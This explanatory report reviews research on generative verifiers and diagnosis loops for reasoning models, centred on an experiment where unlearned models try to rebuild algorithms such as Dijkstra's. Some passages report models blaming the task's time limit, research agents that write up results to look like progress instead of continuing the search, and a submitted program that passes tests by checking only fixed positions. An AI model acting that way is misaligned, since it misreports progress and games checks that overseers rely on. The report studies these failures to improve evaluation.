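# Generative verifiers and failure diagnosis: do they keep reasoning models exploring?

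## How a loop of solving, checking and retrying works

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of working before it gives an answer. When it fails a hard problem, whoever runs it can report the failure and ask for another attempt, or pass the failed attempt to a second model that explains what went wrong for the first model to use. The first model is called the generator. The second is called a generative verifier because it checks the attempt by writing text. Its output can include a verdict, which accepts or rejects the attempt, and a diagnosis, which explains the fault.

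The diagnosis might lead the generator to approaches it had not tried, or it might only help it solve more reliably the problems it could already solve sometimes. Most controlled experiments on this question use open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so their results don't establish limits on the strongest systems of late 2026.

### One task, four rounds

Zhao, Luo and colleagues ran such a loop on classic algorithms in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026). They first used extra training to suppress a model's recall of one algorithm, then gave it a programming task that calls for that algorithm. In one transcript, the model is Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open model with four billion parameters, and the suppressed algorithm is Dijkstra's method for shortest paths. The task gives a network of N nodes joined by M one-way links, each with a non-negative length.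 The program must find the shortest distance from one node to every other in time that grows no faster than N² + M.

In round one, the model submitted nothing. Its working includes the line "I'm really stuck", and a trial run of its code printed a distance of 1 to every other node. In round two, it submitted a program that gave a wrong answer in the tests. The verifier's diagnosis was that the program treated every link as having length 1. In round three, the model fell back on Bellman–Ford, a slower method for the same problem, and the program ran out of time. The verifier's diagnosis was that Bellman–Ford takes time proportional to N × M, which is N³ on a dense network. In round four, the model came up with the idea of scanning all the unprocessed nodes at each step for the one with the smallest distance so far, which is Dijkstra's algorithm in its simplest form. This program passed the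 tests, and the loop stopped.

The transcript doesn't show whether the diagnosis helped. The diagnosis in round three repeated a point the model had already written in round one, that Bellman–Ford was too slow for the task. Only a comparison of many runs with and without the diagnosis can show what it adds.

The verifier's prompt contained the problem, the submitted code and the test result, with an instruction to explain the failure but not mention the correct solution. Without that instruction, a verifier able to produce the correct algorithm could reveal it to the solver.

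### The loop in notation

Write x for the problem, G for the generator and V for the verifier. Then:

y₀ ← G(x)  
(vₜ, fₜ) ← V(x, yₜ)  
yₜ₊₁ ← G(x, yₜ, fₜ)

The first line produces an attempt from the problem alone. The second produces a verdict v and feedback f, where f may be a full diagnosis, a bare error message or nothing. The third produces the next attempt. The second and third lines repeat until the verdict is "accept" or the loop has used its R rounds (20 in Zhao and colleagues' work). Each arrow involves chance because a language model samples its words, so the same prompt can lead to different attempts.

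The third line is an example of refinement, in which the generator uses the last attempt, the feedback, or both to make its next attempt. In resampling, the third line becomes yₜ₊₁ ← G(x), and the generator starts again from the original problem. Resampling discards information, but it also avoids anchoring, where a failed attempt in the prompt can pull the model towards copying it. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that in small code models, resampling outperformed every form of repair at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and matched the best of them at 7 billion.

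The practice took shape in two 2023 papers. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it, with all the earlier drafts and criticisms in the prompt. This helped a good deal with dialogue and code but hardly at all with mathematics, where the model usually could not tell whether its answer contained an error. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a model turn each failure into a short written lesson and keep it in memory for the next attempt. They reported that GPT-4 solved 91% of a standard set of Python exercises with this method, compared with 80% without it.

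Later comparisons have been less favorable. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found neither method significantly better than drawing more independent samples when each approach could generate the same amount of text. *VRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of computer-control tasks, compared Reflexion with plain retrying on more recent models. Reflexion did better with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 nano, but worse with GLM-4.7-FlashX.

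### A number or a written check

Before generative verifiers, the usual verifier was a classifier. It read a problem and a solution and returned a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that the solution was correct. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained language models to write instead. Their verifier goes through the solution step by step and then answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes". Since a written check can itself go wrong, they sampled K = 32 checks c₁ to c_K and averaged:

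score(x, y) = (1/K) × Σ p(Yes | x, y, cᵢ)

One example is a word problem about a man who cancels a $60 cable package. He replaces it with Netflix for $10 and a bundle of two other services, which cost $10 each before a 20% discount. The solution being checked leaves out the word "each", so it prices the bundle at $8 and gets a saving of $42 instead of $34. The classifier scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier recalculated the bundle price as $16 and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015.

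That example was hand-picked. Across a set of grade-school problems, the share solved rose from 73% to 93.4% when a generative verifier picked the best of 16 solutions. Some of that rise comes from having 16 solutions to pick from, which helps any verifier. The comparison with a classifier is cleaner on harder competition problems, where the generative verifier matched the classifier's best result with 6.4 times fewer solutions. The generator was Gemini 1.0 Pro and the verifiers were small Gemma models, all now several generations old.

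Zhang and colleagues used the written check only to choose among finished answers and never gave it to the generator. The loop also gives the check to the generator as advice.

### Judging and explaining

Judging an attempt and explaining its fault are separate jobs that different parts of a system can do. In the Dijkstra example, the test suite judged the program, and the verifier only explained the fault after the program failed. A poor verifier can waste rounds with bad explanations, but it can end the loop on a wrong answer only if it also judges the attempts.

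Shinn and colleagues tested the two jobs separately on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60% of them. It solved 68% when it also wrote its own tests (judging) and written reflections on its failures (explaining). With tests but no reflections it solved 60%, and with reflections but no tests it solved 52%, which is worse than not looping at all. Shinn and colleagues attribute that drop to the model being unable to tell when a program was finished, so it kept editing programs that already worked. Each of these gaps is only four problems, too few to put much weight on their size, but the design is sound because it changes one job while holding the other fixed.

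The choice of checker also matters. A self-verifier is the same model as the generator, given a different prompt. A single model can solve, check and revise (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*). A stronger verifier is a model that is more capable than the generator but can still make mistakes. An oracle is a checker that the experimenter treats as always right, such as a comparison with a known answer or a program that checks formal proofs. Its verdict may come without an explanation.

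Test suites only approximate oracles. In another of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, a program must find the element that fills more than half of a list. The model Gemma-4-12B submitted a program that checked only 64 positions, chosen by a fixed formula, and it passed every test. Because the positions are predictable, the program fails on a list that has other elements in exactly those places. Zhao and colleagues read every accepted program by hand and did not count false passes of this kind.

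Two numbers describe how well a verifier judges. The true accept rate is the share of correct attempts that it accepts, and the false accept rate is the share of incorrect attempts that it accepts. The chance that an accepted answer is right also depends on how hard the problems are. Suppose a verifier has a true accept rate of 90% and a false accept rate of 50%. If 800 of 1,000 attempts are correct, it accepts 720 correct attempts and 100 incorrect ones, so about 12% of what it accepts is wrong. If only 50 are correct, the same verifier accepts 45 correct attempts and 475 incorrect ones, so about 91% of what it accepts is wrong. Papers do not always report the same quantity. For example, the "false positive" figure that Shinn and colleagues give is the share of passing programs that are wrong, not the false accept rate.

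### Counting successes

A trial is a whole loop, started afresh without information from other trials, and a round is one attempt within that loop, made using information about the failures before it. (Shinn and colleagues use "trial" for what this report calls a round.) Zhao and colleagues ran 128 trials for each algorithm, with up to 20 rounds in each. Compute can therefore go to more trials or more rounds, and there is no reason to expect both to have the same effect. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models that use tools, and reports success against both the number of samples and the number of interaction steps.

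The basic measure of success is pass@1, the average success of a single attempt. Its extension, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it, researchers draw n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute the following, which *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) states in full:

pass@k = average over problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all failures. With ten attempts, two of them correct, the fraction for k = 5 is 56/252, and pass@5 is 78%. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, gives 67% on the same data. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that the simpler formula consistently underestimates pass@k.

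Coverage is the share of problems solved at least once within the budget. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) raised one model's coverage on a set of real software issues from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250, by repeated sampling alone. Pass@k averaged over problems is the expected coverage after k attempts, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also notes. In the algorithm experiment, each trial is one attempt and consists of a whole loop. The recovery rate is the share of trials that succeed, so it is pass@1 for whole loops, and coverage is the share of the 20 algorithms that the model recovers in at least one trial.

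The recovery rate can change without any change in coverage, and vice versa. Suppose a generator attempts ten problems, with ten trials at each. When it receives only the verdict "wrong", it solves problems 1 to 5 in two trials out of ten and never solves the rest. With a diagnosis, it solves the same five problems in four trials out of ten, which doubles the recovery rate but leaves coverage the same. Another system that solves every problem in exactly one trial has the same recovery rate as the generator without a diagnosis, but twice the coverage.

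| System | Successes in ten trials | Average success (pass@1) | pass@5 | Coverage after ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 2 on each of problems 1–5, none on 6–10 | 10% | 39% | 50% |
| Verdict and diagnosis | 4 on each of problems 1–5, none on 6–10 | 20% | 49% | 50% |
| Broad but unreliable | 1 on every problem | 10% | 50% | 100% |

Adding the diagnosis doubles average success but doesn't solve any additional problems. The third system is no better than the first on average success, yet it solves twice as many problems at least once. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) calls training "sharpening" when it raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k at large k flat or lower, and "expansion" when it raises pass@k at large k as well. In those terms, the gain from diagnosis in the table is sharpening.

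The real one seems to have done the same. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Zhao and colleagues found that adding a verifier raised the recovery rate, while coverage stayed at 10 of the 20 algorithms. A coverage figure holds only for the number of trials used to measure it. If a model could recover an algorithm in one trial out of a hundred, it would still have about a 28% chance of failing in all of 128 independent trials.

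## What failed attempts do to exploration, and what a diagnosis changes

To study how a model looks for an approach, an experimenter needs problems with known solutions that the model can't answer from memory. Classic algorithms have known solutions, but they appear many times in every language model's training data. Training a new model on text with one algorithm removed would avoid this, but would cost far too much. Zhao and colleagues instead applied unlearning to existing models. Unlearning is extra training that suppresses one piece of knowledge and is meant to leave the rest intact.

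### Suppressing an algorithm

The unlearning had two stages. In the first, the model trained on about 3,000 examples that paired a question about the algorithm with some version of "I don't know". In the second, it repeatedly answered 40 to 60 questions about the algorithm, and another language model graded each answer. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was readable and showed no knowledge of the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. Some questions named the algorithm ("What is Dijkstra's algorithm?"), and others named a problem it solves ("How to solve the shortest path problem?"). The training also included about 20,000 ordinary questions, with the original model's own answers, to preserve the model's other abilities.

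To check the result, Zhao and colleagues used about 50 test questions per algorithm and had a language model judge each answer five times. This test can show that a model no longer describes the algorithm when asked, but not that the knowledge is gone. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that traces may remain in the model and influence what it does next.

The model then had to rebuild the algorithm. It received a programming task for which the suppressed algorithm is the best known method, and it could run Python code before submitting a program. Each task came in eight variants (one version of Dijkstra's problem replaces nodes and links with altars and leylines), and the 128 trials were spread over them. The time limit was a reference implementation's slowest average running time on any test case, plus a tenth of a second, so a slower method would fail even if all its answers were right.

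Before unlearning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking passed these tests in 80.7% of trials, including every trial on Dijkstra's problem. After unlearning, it passed an average of 30.1% with the same set-up.

### Thought collapse

That 30.1% recovery rate is for trials in which a self-verifier diagnosed each failed submission. Without a verifier, the rate was 20.5%, though the model still saw the test result, for example that its program had given a wrong answer or run out of time. So the experiment compares a test result alone with a test result plus a diagnosis.

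With 20 algorithms and 128 trials each, the two rates correspond to roughly 525 and 770 successes out of 2,560, a gap too large to be sampling luck. A stronger verifier raised the rate further to 36.6%.

Without a diagnosis, the model's outputs grew shorter from round to round. In early rounds it typically considered several families of algorithms and ways of storing the data, but later rounds contained fewer ideas and more generic reasoning. In extreme cases the model stopped working on the problem or blamed its failure on the testing environment. Zhao and colleagues call this decline thought collapse. With a verifier, outputs stayed longer, and successful trials tended to take more rounds.

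*GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had already used the name for a different problem, in which a model learning a card game by reinforcement learning began to produce the same thought whatever cards it saw. Training had changed that model's weights, whereas in a failed trial of the algorithm experiment only the prompt changes.

### Three trials on Dijkstra's problem

Zhao and colleagues published three abridged transcripts of the unlearned Qwen3-4B-Thinking working on Dijkstra's problem. The first is the four-round success described earlier. Its opening round looks a lot like thought collapse. The model wrote "I give up" and suggested that the request was flawed, before any submission had failed. Since the model went on to succeed, despairing phrases are a poor sign that a trial will fail.

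In the second trial, the model also had a self-verifier. In round 1 it submitted Bellman–Ford, which exceeded the time limit, and the verifier correctly diagnosed the method as too slow for the task. The model submitted Bellman–Ford again in rounds 10 and 20 and got the same diagnosis both times. By round 20 it had concluded that "perhaps there's a mistake" in the task's time limit.

The third trial had no verifier. By round three the model had worked out on its own that Bellman–Ford was too slow. In round ten it wrote that the time requirement must be incorrect and that Bellman–Ford was the intended solution. Its reasoning in round 20 was only two sentences long, ending with "I'll submit the code one last time." It then submitted the same program, line for line, that had ended the second trial.

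In both failed trials, the model had the right idea and dropped it. In round ten of the second trial, it considered using a priority queue, a data structure that always returns the smallest item, to process nodes in order of their current distance. This is Dijkstra's algorithm, but the model rejected it with the remark "But that's for Prim's algorithm", a related method that finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that joins all the nodes. It dropped the same idea for the same reason in round three of the third trial.

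The unlearning may have caused this mistake. Under the grader's instructions for Dijkstra's algorithm, an answer earned no reward if it said that a priority queue could solve the shortest-path problem, or that Prim's algorithm could be used for it. Training therefore pushed the model away from the connection it needed. The task prompt may have contributed, since it asks for "a brand-new approach" and tells the model not to just adapt existing algorithms. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the model went on to submit Bellman–Ford, another existing algorithm.

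The diagnosis could not correct the mistake, because the verifier's prompt left out the model's working. The verifier could repeatedly and correctly explain why Bellman–Ford was too slow, but its prompt did not show that the model had considered a better method and set it aside. A verifier that was also given the working might have caught this, though it would then have been hard to explain the error without giving away the solution.

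The successful trial may have been partly a case of recall. In round four, the model wrote that it could meet the time limit "if we don't use a heap" and scanned all the unprocessed nodes instead. A heap is the usual way to build a priority queue, and textbooks use one in the faster version of Dijkstra's algorithm for sparse networks. The model may have been working from a half-suppressed memory of that version.

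### Why length is a weak measure

Zhao and colleagues measured thought collapse by counting the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model produced in each round, and took a drop in length as a sign of less exploration. The second Dijkstra trial shows one problem with this measure, because its last round is longer than the undiagnosed trial's but ends in the same program.

Reasoning can also shrink when nothing has failed. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models the same problems alone and after other material. In one condition, the conversation already contained an unrelated problem. On olympiad mathematics, this cut Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning from 28,771 tokens to 17,404, and its accuracy from 74.5% to 67.0%. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning fell by 74%, with hardly any loss of accuracy. Kimi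 K2 Thinking, however, wrote slightly more on the olympiad problems. When Rodionov and colleagues looked closely at another model, Qwen3-32B, they found that most of the missing text was from after it had first stated an answer, where it would normally check its work.

By round ten of a failed trial, the conversation is long, and that alone probably shortens the model's reasoning somewhat. Failure may therefore not explain the entire decline without a verifier. Conversation length has more trouble explaining the difference between the two conditions. A diagnosis adds text, which on Rodionov and colleagues' evidence should shorten the reasoning further, but in the algorithm experiment the reasoning stayed longer with a diagnosis than without one.

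The averages are also hard to compare because a trial stops when it succeeds. The later rounds therefore contain only trials that are still failing, and the two conditions lose different trials. A cleaner comparison would follow a fixed group, such as the trials that ran for all 20 rounds, and report each algorithm separately.

Long outputs can also contain little new material. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) ran 12-turn conversations in which models repeatedly revised their own output. When asked to make a research idea more novel, Llama-3.1-8B ended with a response more than 16 times as long as its first, but less than 8.4% of its phrases were new to the conversation. Given the same instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 ended with a response about four times as long as its first, and 84% of its phrases were new.

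Short outputs can be good. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared ten reasoning models on mathematics and science and found that, within the same question, shorter reasoning was more often correct. The share of steps spent on abandoned branches predicted correctness better than length did. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) describes a method that cut dialogue agents' reasoning per decision by 42% to 81.5%. With a Qwen model, the agents also did better at persuasion, emotional support and social goals. A fall in length is therefore a reason to read the transcripts, but it doesn't establish that the model has stopped exploring.

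### Better measures of exploration

The most direct measure is the number of new approaches in each round. Let A_r be the set of approaches that the model considers in round r. Then:

new approaches in round r = the number of approaches in A_r that are in none of A₁, …, A_{r−1}

The hard part is deciding when two attempts share an approach. In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a larger language model to read all the attempts at a problem together and group those with the same overall plan, ignoring differences in notation or wording. For the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0, two solutions that use the quadratic formula belong in one group even if one shows more steps, while a solution that factors the left side into (x − 2)(x − 3) belongs in another. Measures based on the words alone can treat the two quadratic-formula solutions as different.

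In the Dijkstra transcripts, the successful trial has three approaches in three submissions: treating every link as having length 1, Bellman–Ford, and scanning for the nearest node. The second trial has one approach in its three published rounds. Counting only submissions would miss the priority queue, which appears only in the working, so the judge has to read the working too and should record whether the model developed an idea or dropped it within a sentence.

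A similarity score can replace the judge when there are too many programs to read. Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, trained a small model to turn each program into a list of numbers, so that programs with similar algorithms get similar lists. They then computed the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains. For n programs, it starts from a table of the similarity between every pair. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of that table after dividing every entry by n, then:

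Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score is 1 if all the programs are the same and n if they have nothing in common. If two of three programs are identical and the third is completely different, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 1.89. On 1,000 programming problems, pools of human solutions averaged 14.27. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most varied of 24 models, scored 4.84 from 50 samples per problem.

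The score depends on how accurate the underlying similarity measure is. When a panel of large models has rated one pair of programs as different and another as alike, Jangra and Muresan's measure ranks the two pairs correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They built the measure on correct solutions, and it isn't clear that it would work as well on the many broken or half-finished programs in a failed trial.

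Similarity to the last attempt is easier to compute. Javaji and colleagues call one version volatility. If V(t) is the list of numbers that represents the output at turn t, then:

volatility(t) = 1 − cosine similarity of V(t − 1) and V(t)

An exact copy scores 0. Other versions count shared phrases. For example, *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* uses the share of four-word sequences in the current reasoning that also appear in the agent's earlier reasoning. These measures detect when a model is stuck, but they can't distinguish a new approach from a rewording of an old one, and they miss a model that alternates between two old ideas.

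Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the tendency to repeat a failed action from the model's probabilities, without waiting for a new attempt. He compared the probability of the action before the failure with its probability once the action and its error message were in the prompt. The models were very small, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and the actions were calls to software tools or short programs. When the choice was among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

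When a problem has a short final answer, counting the different answers is enough to measure exploration. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call an answer effective if the model hasn't given it in an earlier turn. The number of effective answers divided by the number of turns is 1 when every answer is new, and falls towards 0 as more answers are repeats.

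Some repetition is inevitable even if the model ignores its history. If it gives answer y with probability q(y), the chance that two independent attempts agree is the sum of q(y)² over all answers. A model that gives one answer 70% of the time and three others 10% each would repeat itself 52% of the time by chance (0.49 + 0.03). Only repetition above that rate shows that the history is reducing exploration.

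None of these measures shows whether the new ideas are any good. To test that, an experimenter can compute pass@k after each round, using the same formula as before but counting only the trials that have succeeded by the end of that round as successes.

Suppose two of ten trials on a problem succeed in round one and two more succeed by round 20. Pass@5 rises from 78% to 98%, but pass@10 is 100% from the start because some trials had already solved the problem in round one. On a problem with no successes, pass@k stays at 0 for every k. So when k is close to n, a rise over the rounds means that later rounds have solved new problems. Zhao and colleagues plotted coverage by round. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking with a self-verifier and 128 trials, coverage reached its final value in the first round.

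A related measure is each round's success rate among the trials still running. If 20 of 100 trials on a problem succeed in round one, and 8 of the remaining 80 succeed in round two, the rate falls from 20% to 10%. A new trial is therefore twice as likely to succeed in its first round as a continuing trial is in its second.

### Do other models give up?

Repetition after failure is well documented. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on single attempts at mathematics problems, then gave it five turns at each problem, telling it only to try again. In about 70% of the cases where all five turns failed, it gave the same wrong answer every time. The same kind of training lowered the share of different answers in models of up to 32 billion parameters, in one case from 78.0% to 65.7%. When they instead trained the model on multi-turn conversations, with the same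 minimal feedback and a penalty for repeated answers, its success over several turns rose by up to 14%. So at least some of the repetition comes from training, and different training can reduce it without showing the model a diagnosis.

Larger models get stuck too. *OdysseyArena* (2026) tests whether models can discover the rules of an environment by acting in it, and includes a manual review of 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 38 of them, the model settled on a poor strategy without systematically testing alternatives. In 13, it kept repeating actions after receiving feedback that they were invalid. In *TurnBench-MS* (2025), which tests reasoning over several turns, many models reached no further conclusions along a line of reasoning after their first mistake in it.

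The closest match to thought collapse comes from *Agon* (2026), a report on a system of AI agents that carry out research. The report describes some agents that abandoned a direction after one negative result, and others that kept adjusting the same method until a person ordered them to look for alternatives. After several failures, some agents started writing up the results, which looked like progress but ended the search. These are the developers' observations, without counts or a comparison group, so they show that the behavior occurs in a working system but not how often.

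Some models express despair far more often than others. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) tested models under repeated rejection, mostly on puzzles that had no solution. Gemma 27B Instruct produced highly frustrated responses 35% of the time, while every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families did so less than 1% of the time. Further training on just 280 pairs of preferred and rejected answers cut Gemma's rate to 0.3%. The study measured how the models wrote, not how many approaches they tried, and the first Dijkstra trial shows that one doesn't always predict the other.

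### What the comparison can't separate

The diagnosis in Zhao and colleagues' experiment gave the model information about the fault, but it also added a message to the conversation, which might have prompted more work whatever it contained. Separating these effects would require a third condition, in which the test result comes with a message of similar length but no useful content. If recovery in that condition were close to 30%, the explanation would have added little. A fourth condition could supply a real diagnosis of a different program, which would show whether the model was responding to the details or only to the tone of an expert review.

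Other researchers have used controls like these. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) compared a model after seven rejections with the same model after seven neutral turns, to separate the effect of rejection from that of a long conversation. Its rate of rule-breaking was 65% after the rejections and 49% after the neutral turns. Gumaan replaced the error message with a bare acknowledgement that the call had been received, and 83% of the increase in repetition remained, so most of the increase came from having the failed call in the prompt, whatever the message said about it. In small code models, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* found no detectable difference between real execution feedback and a placebo. Those results concern error messages, not written diagnoses, but they make the missing control more important.

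Diagnosis also takes computation. A self-verifier is the same model run again on the failed program and prompted only to identify what is wrong with it. Part of the gain may come from that extra reasoning, and the same number of tokens could have been used for more trials without a verifier.

Zhao and colleagues also did only one unlearning run for each model and algorithm, which limits the result. Both conditions used the same unlearned model, so uneven forgetting can't explain the gap between them. But another run might have left different traces of the algorithm, and a diagnosis may help most when there is a trace to find. If so, the gain would be better evidence that a diagnosis helps a model recover a suppressed memory than that it helps a model discover a method.

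They also tried a gentler form of suppression, which blocks the tokens that begin algorithms' names but leaves the model's weights unchanged. For Dijkstra's problem, this meant blocking 42 tokens. Even so, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved that problem in 93% of trials, and it averaged 57.9% over all 20 algorithms, almost twice its rate after unlearning. Two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, averaged 75.9% and 77.8%. However, the recovery rates with and without a verifier are only for the unlearned Qwen3-4B-Thinking. No one has yet measured how much a diagnosis would help the larger models, or a model whose weights had not been altered.

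## Choosing the verifier: the model itself, a stronger model or an oracle

The simplest verifier to set up is the model that made the mistake, given a new prompt. This may work because checking is often easier than solving. Finding the prime factors of a large number can take an enormous amount of computation, for example, while checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. But if the model made the mistake because it didn't know something, it still won't know it when it checks the answer, so it may miss the error.

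Logic-grid puzzles are a good test of the argument for self-checking because they can be hard to solve, but checking a solution only requires going through the clues. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 of them for *ZebraLogic*. Each has a row of houses, and clues such as "The person who likes milk is Eric" determine details such as who lives in each house and what they drink. The largest puzzles have more than ten billion possible arrangements. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 31.7% of the puzzles. When a follow-up message asked it to look for mistakes and correct them, its score rose to 33.0%. After a second such message, it fell to 32.1%. A model can therefore gain little from checking its answer even when the answer is easy to check.

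### When tests supply the verdict

The algorithm experiment tests the argument about missing knowledge unusually directly, because the self-verifier was the unlearned model itself and so lacked the same knowledge as the generator. Even so, its published diagnoses of the Dijkstra programs were correct. It could work out that Bellman–Ford takes too long without knowing a faster method, since that only requires counting steps.

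The self-verifier also had an easier task than most verifiers. In every condition, the test suite determined whether an attempt had failed, so the verifier only had to explain why.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a stronger verifier, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the same unlearned Qwen3-4B-Thinking as generator. The table below also has a row for high-level hints, which they tested separately with the self-verifier. The third column gives the average over the ten algorithms that the model could recover without a hint.

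| Help for the generator, besides the test result | Recovery rate, all 20 algorithms | Recovery rate, those ten | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 41.0% | 10 of 20 |
| Diagnosis by the self-verifier | 30.1% | 60.2% | 10 of 20 |
| Diagnosis by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.6% | 73.2% | 10 of 20 |
| Diagnosis by the self-verifier and a high-level hint | 38.8% | 73.6% | 13 of 20 |

The stronger verifier raised the recovery rate by 16.1 percentage points. The self-verifier raised it by 9.6, about 60% as much, and neither verifier introduced a new algorithm.

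The 6.5-point gap between the two verifiers is hard to interpret because DeepSeek-V4-Flash is more capable than the generator and also had not undergone unlearning, so it still knew the algorithms that the generator was trying to rebuild. A verifier can obey the instruction not to mention the correct solution and still give the idea away. For example, it could fairly complain that Bellman–Ford keeps re-examining links from nodes whose distance is already final, which reveals most of the idea behind Dijkstra's algorithm.

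Zhao and colleagues report manually checking the accepted programs but not the verifier's messages. Their experiment with hints offers an indirect check on whether those messages revealed the algorithms. For Dijkstra's problem, the high-level hint is to pick the unvisited node that seems closest to the start and use it to update the distances to its neighbors. Hints at this level let the model recover three more algorithms, each in 10% to 16% of trials. With the stronger verifier and no hint, the model recovered none of those three in 128 trials each, so the diagnoses can't regularly have revealed as much about them as the hints did. But on the ten algorithms already within reach, the stronger verifier's diagnoses helped about as much as the explicit hint. Either good criticism is as useful as a hint on those problems, or the criticism contained hints.

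A leak can't explain the self-verifier's 9.6 points, because that verifier had no knowledge that the generator lacked. To test whether the stronger verifier leaks the solution, an experimenter could suppress the algorithm in that model too, or have someone read its diagnoses and mark any that point towards the solution. The same problem arises in training when a teacher that has seen the reference solution writes the diagnoses.

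### When the verifier must also judge

Many problems come without a test suite, so the verifier has to judge for itself whether an attempt is wrong. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (Tripathy and Krishnan, 2026) summarizes two discouraging early studies of this. Huang and colleagues (2023) found that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. They also traced some reported gains to oracle stopping, where the experimenter uses the known answer to decide when the model should stop revising. This keeps the model from changing a correct answer, but it is impossible in real use, where the answer is unknown. Stechly and colleagues (2024) traced the weakness to self-verification, finding that models could propose revisions but could not reliably judge them.

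Those results are for models that are now several generations old. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines when judging succeeds, using GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model served as both generator and verifier on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language.

The verifiers accepted correct solutions less often on harder problems. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and their own answers were more often wrong on hard problems. For 39.1% of the correct solutions they rejected on hard problems, the verifier had made a mistake in its own solving. Checking had no advantage over solving in those cases, because the verifier was solving the problem again.

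The false accept rate showed no consistent relation to difficulty, but it depended heavily on which model wrote the solution. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted about 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. Wrong solutions by weak models often contradict themselves, whereas a strong model may miss a case early and then reason correctly from that mistake, so the later steps look sound. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, which may explain part of the gap, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern. The pattern also held for two Qwen3 verifiers that reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

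A good verifier can partly make up for a weaker generator. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap fell to 2.5 points.

Using a stronger model as the verifier reduced missed errors on problems of medium difficulty, where models that were better at solving the problems were also better at judging other models' solutions. On hard mathematics problems, the verifiers' accuracy leveled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. When problems were very easy or very hard, or the generator was strong, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B performed similarly as verifiers, with GPT-4o improving the results only slightly more and neither improving them by more than about 10 points.

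These models are all well behind the best of late 2026, so 65% is not a ceiling for verifiers in general. The dependence on the generator seems more likely to last than that figure. If better generators make only well-argued errors, verifiers will have to keep improving just to catch the same share of them.

### Same mistakes, different models

A verifier's relation to the generator also matters. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and compared three pairings: a model checking itself, a model checking others in its family (such as Qwen2.5), and a model checking other families. Their measure was verifier gain:

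verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

Verifier gain is zero if the verifier accepts correct and incorrect solutions equally often, even if it accepts 90% of both. To check that the measure is useful, Lu and colleagues had generators retry until a verifier accepted a solution, for up to ten attempts. Generator-verifier pairs with a higher gain improved more.

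Gains were smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked solutions from other model families. Models that solved problems more accurately had higher false accept rates on their own solutions and those of models in the same family, but slightly lower rates on solutions from other families.

For the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, self-checking added almost nothing. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A separate check by the same model may therefore catch few additional errors.

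Yet in the algorithm experiment, a Qwen3 model gained 9.6 points from its own diagnoses. The difference is probably that an outside test had already shown the work was wrong, so the self-verifier only had to find the fault. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the self-verifier first had to detect that something was wrong, often in work that the same model had just checked. Their results also make the two verifiers in the algorithm experiment harder to compare, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash differed from the generator in family as well as in strength.

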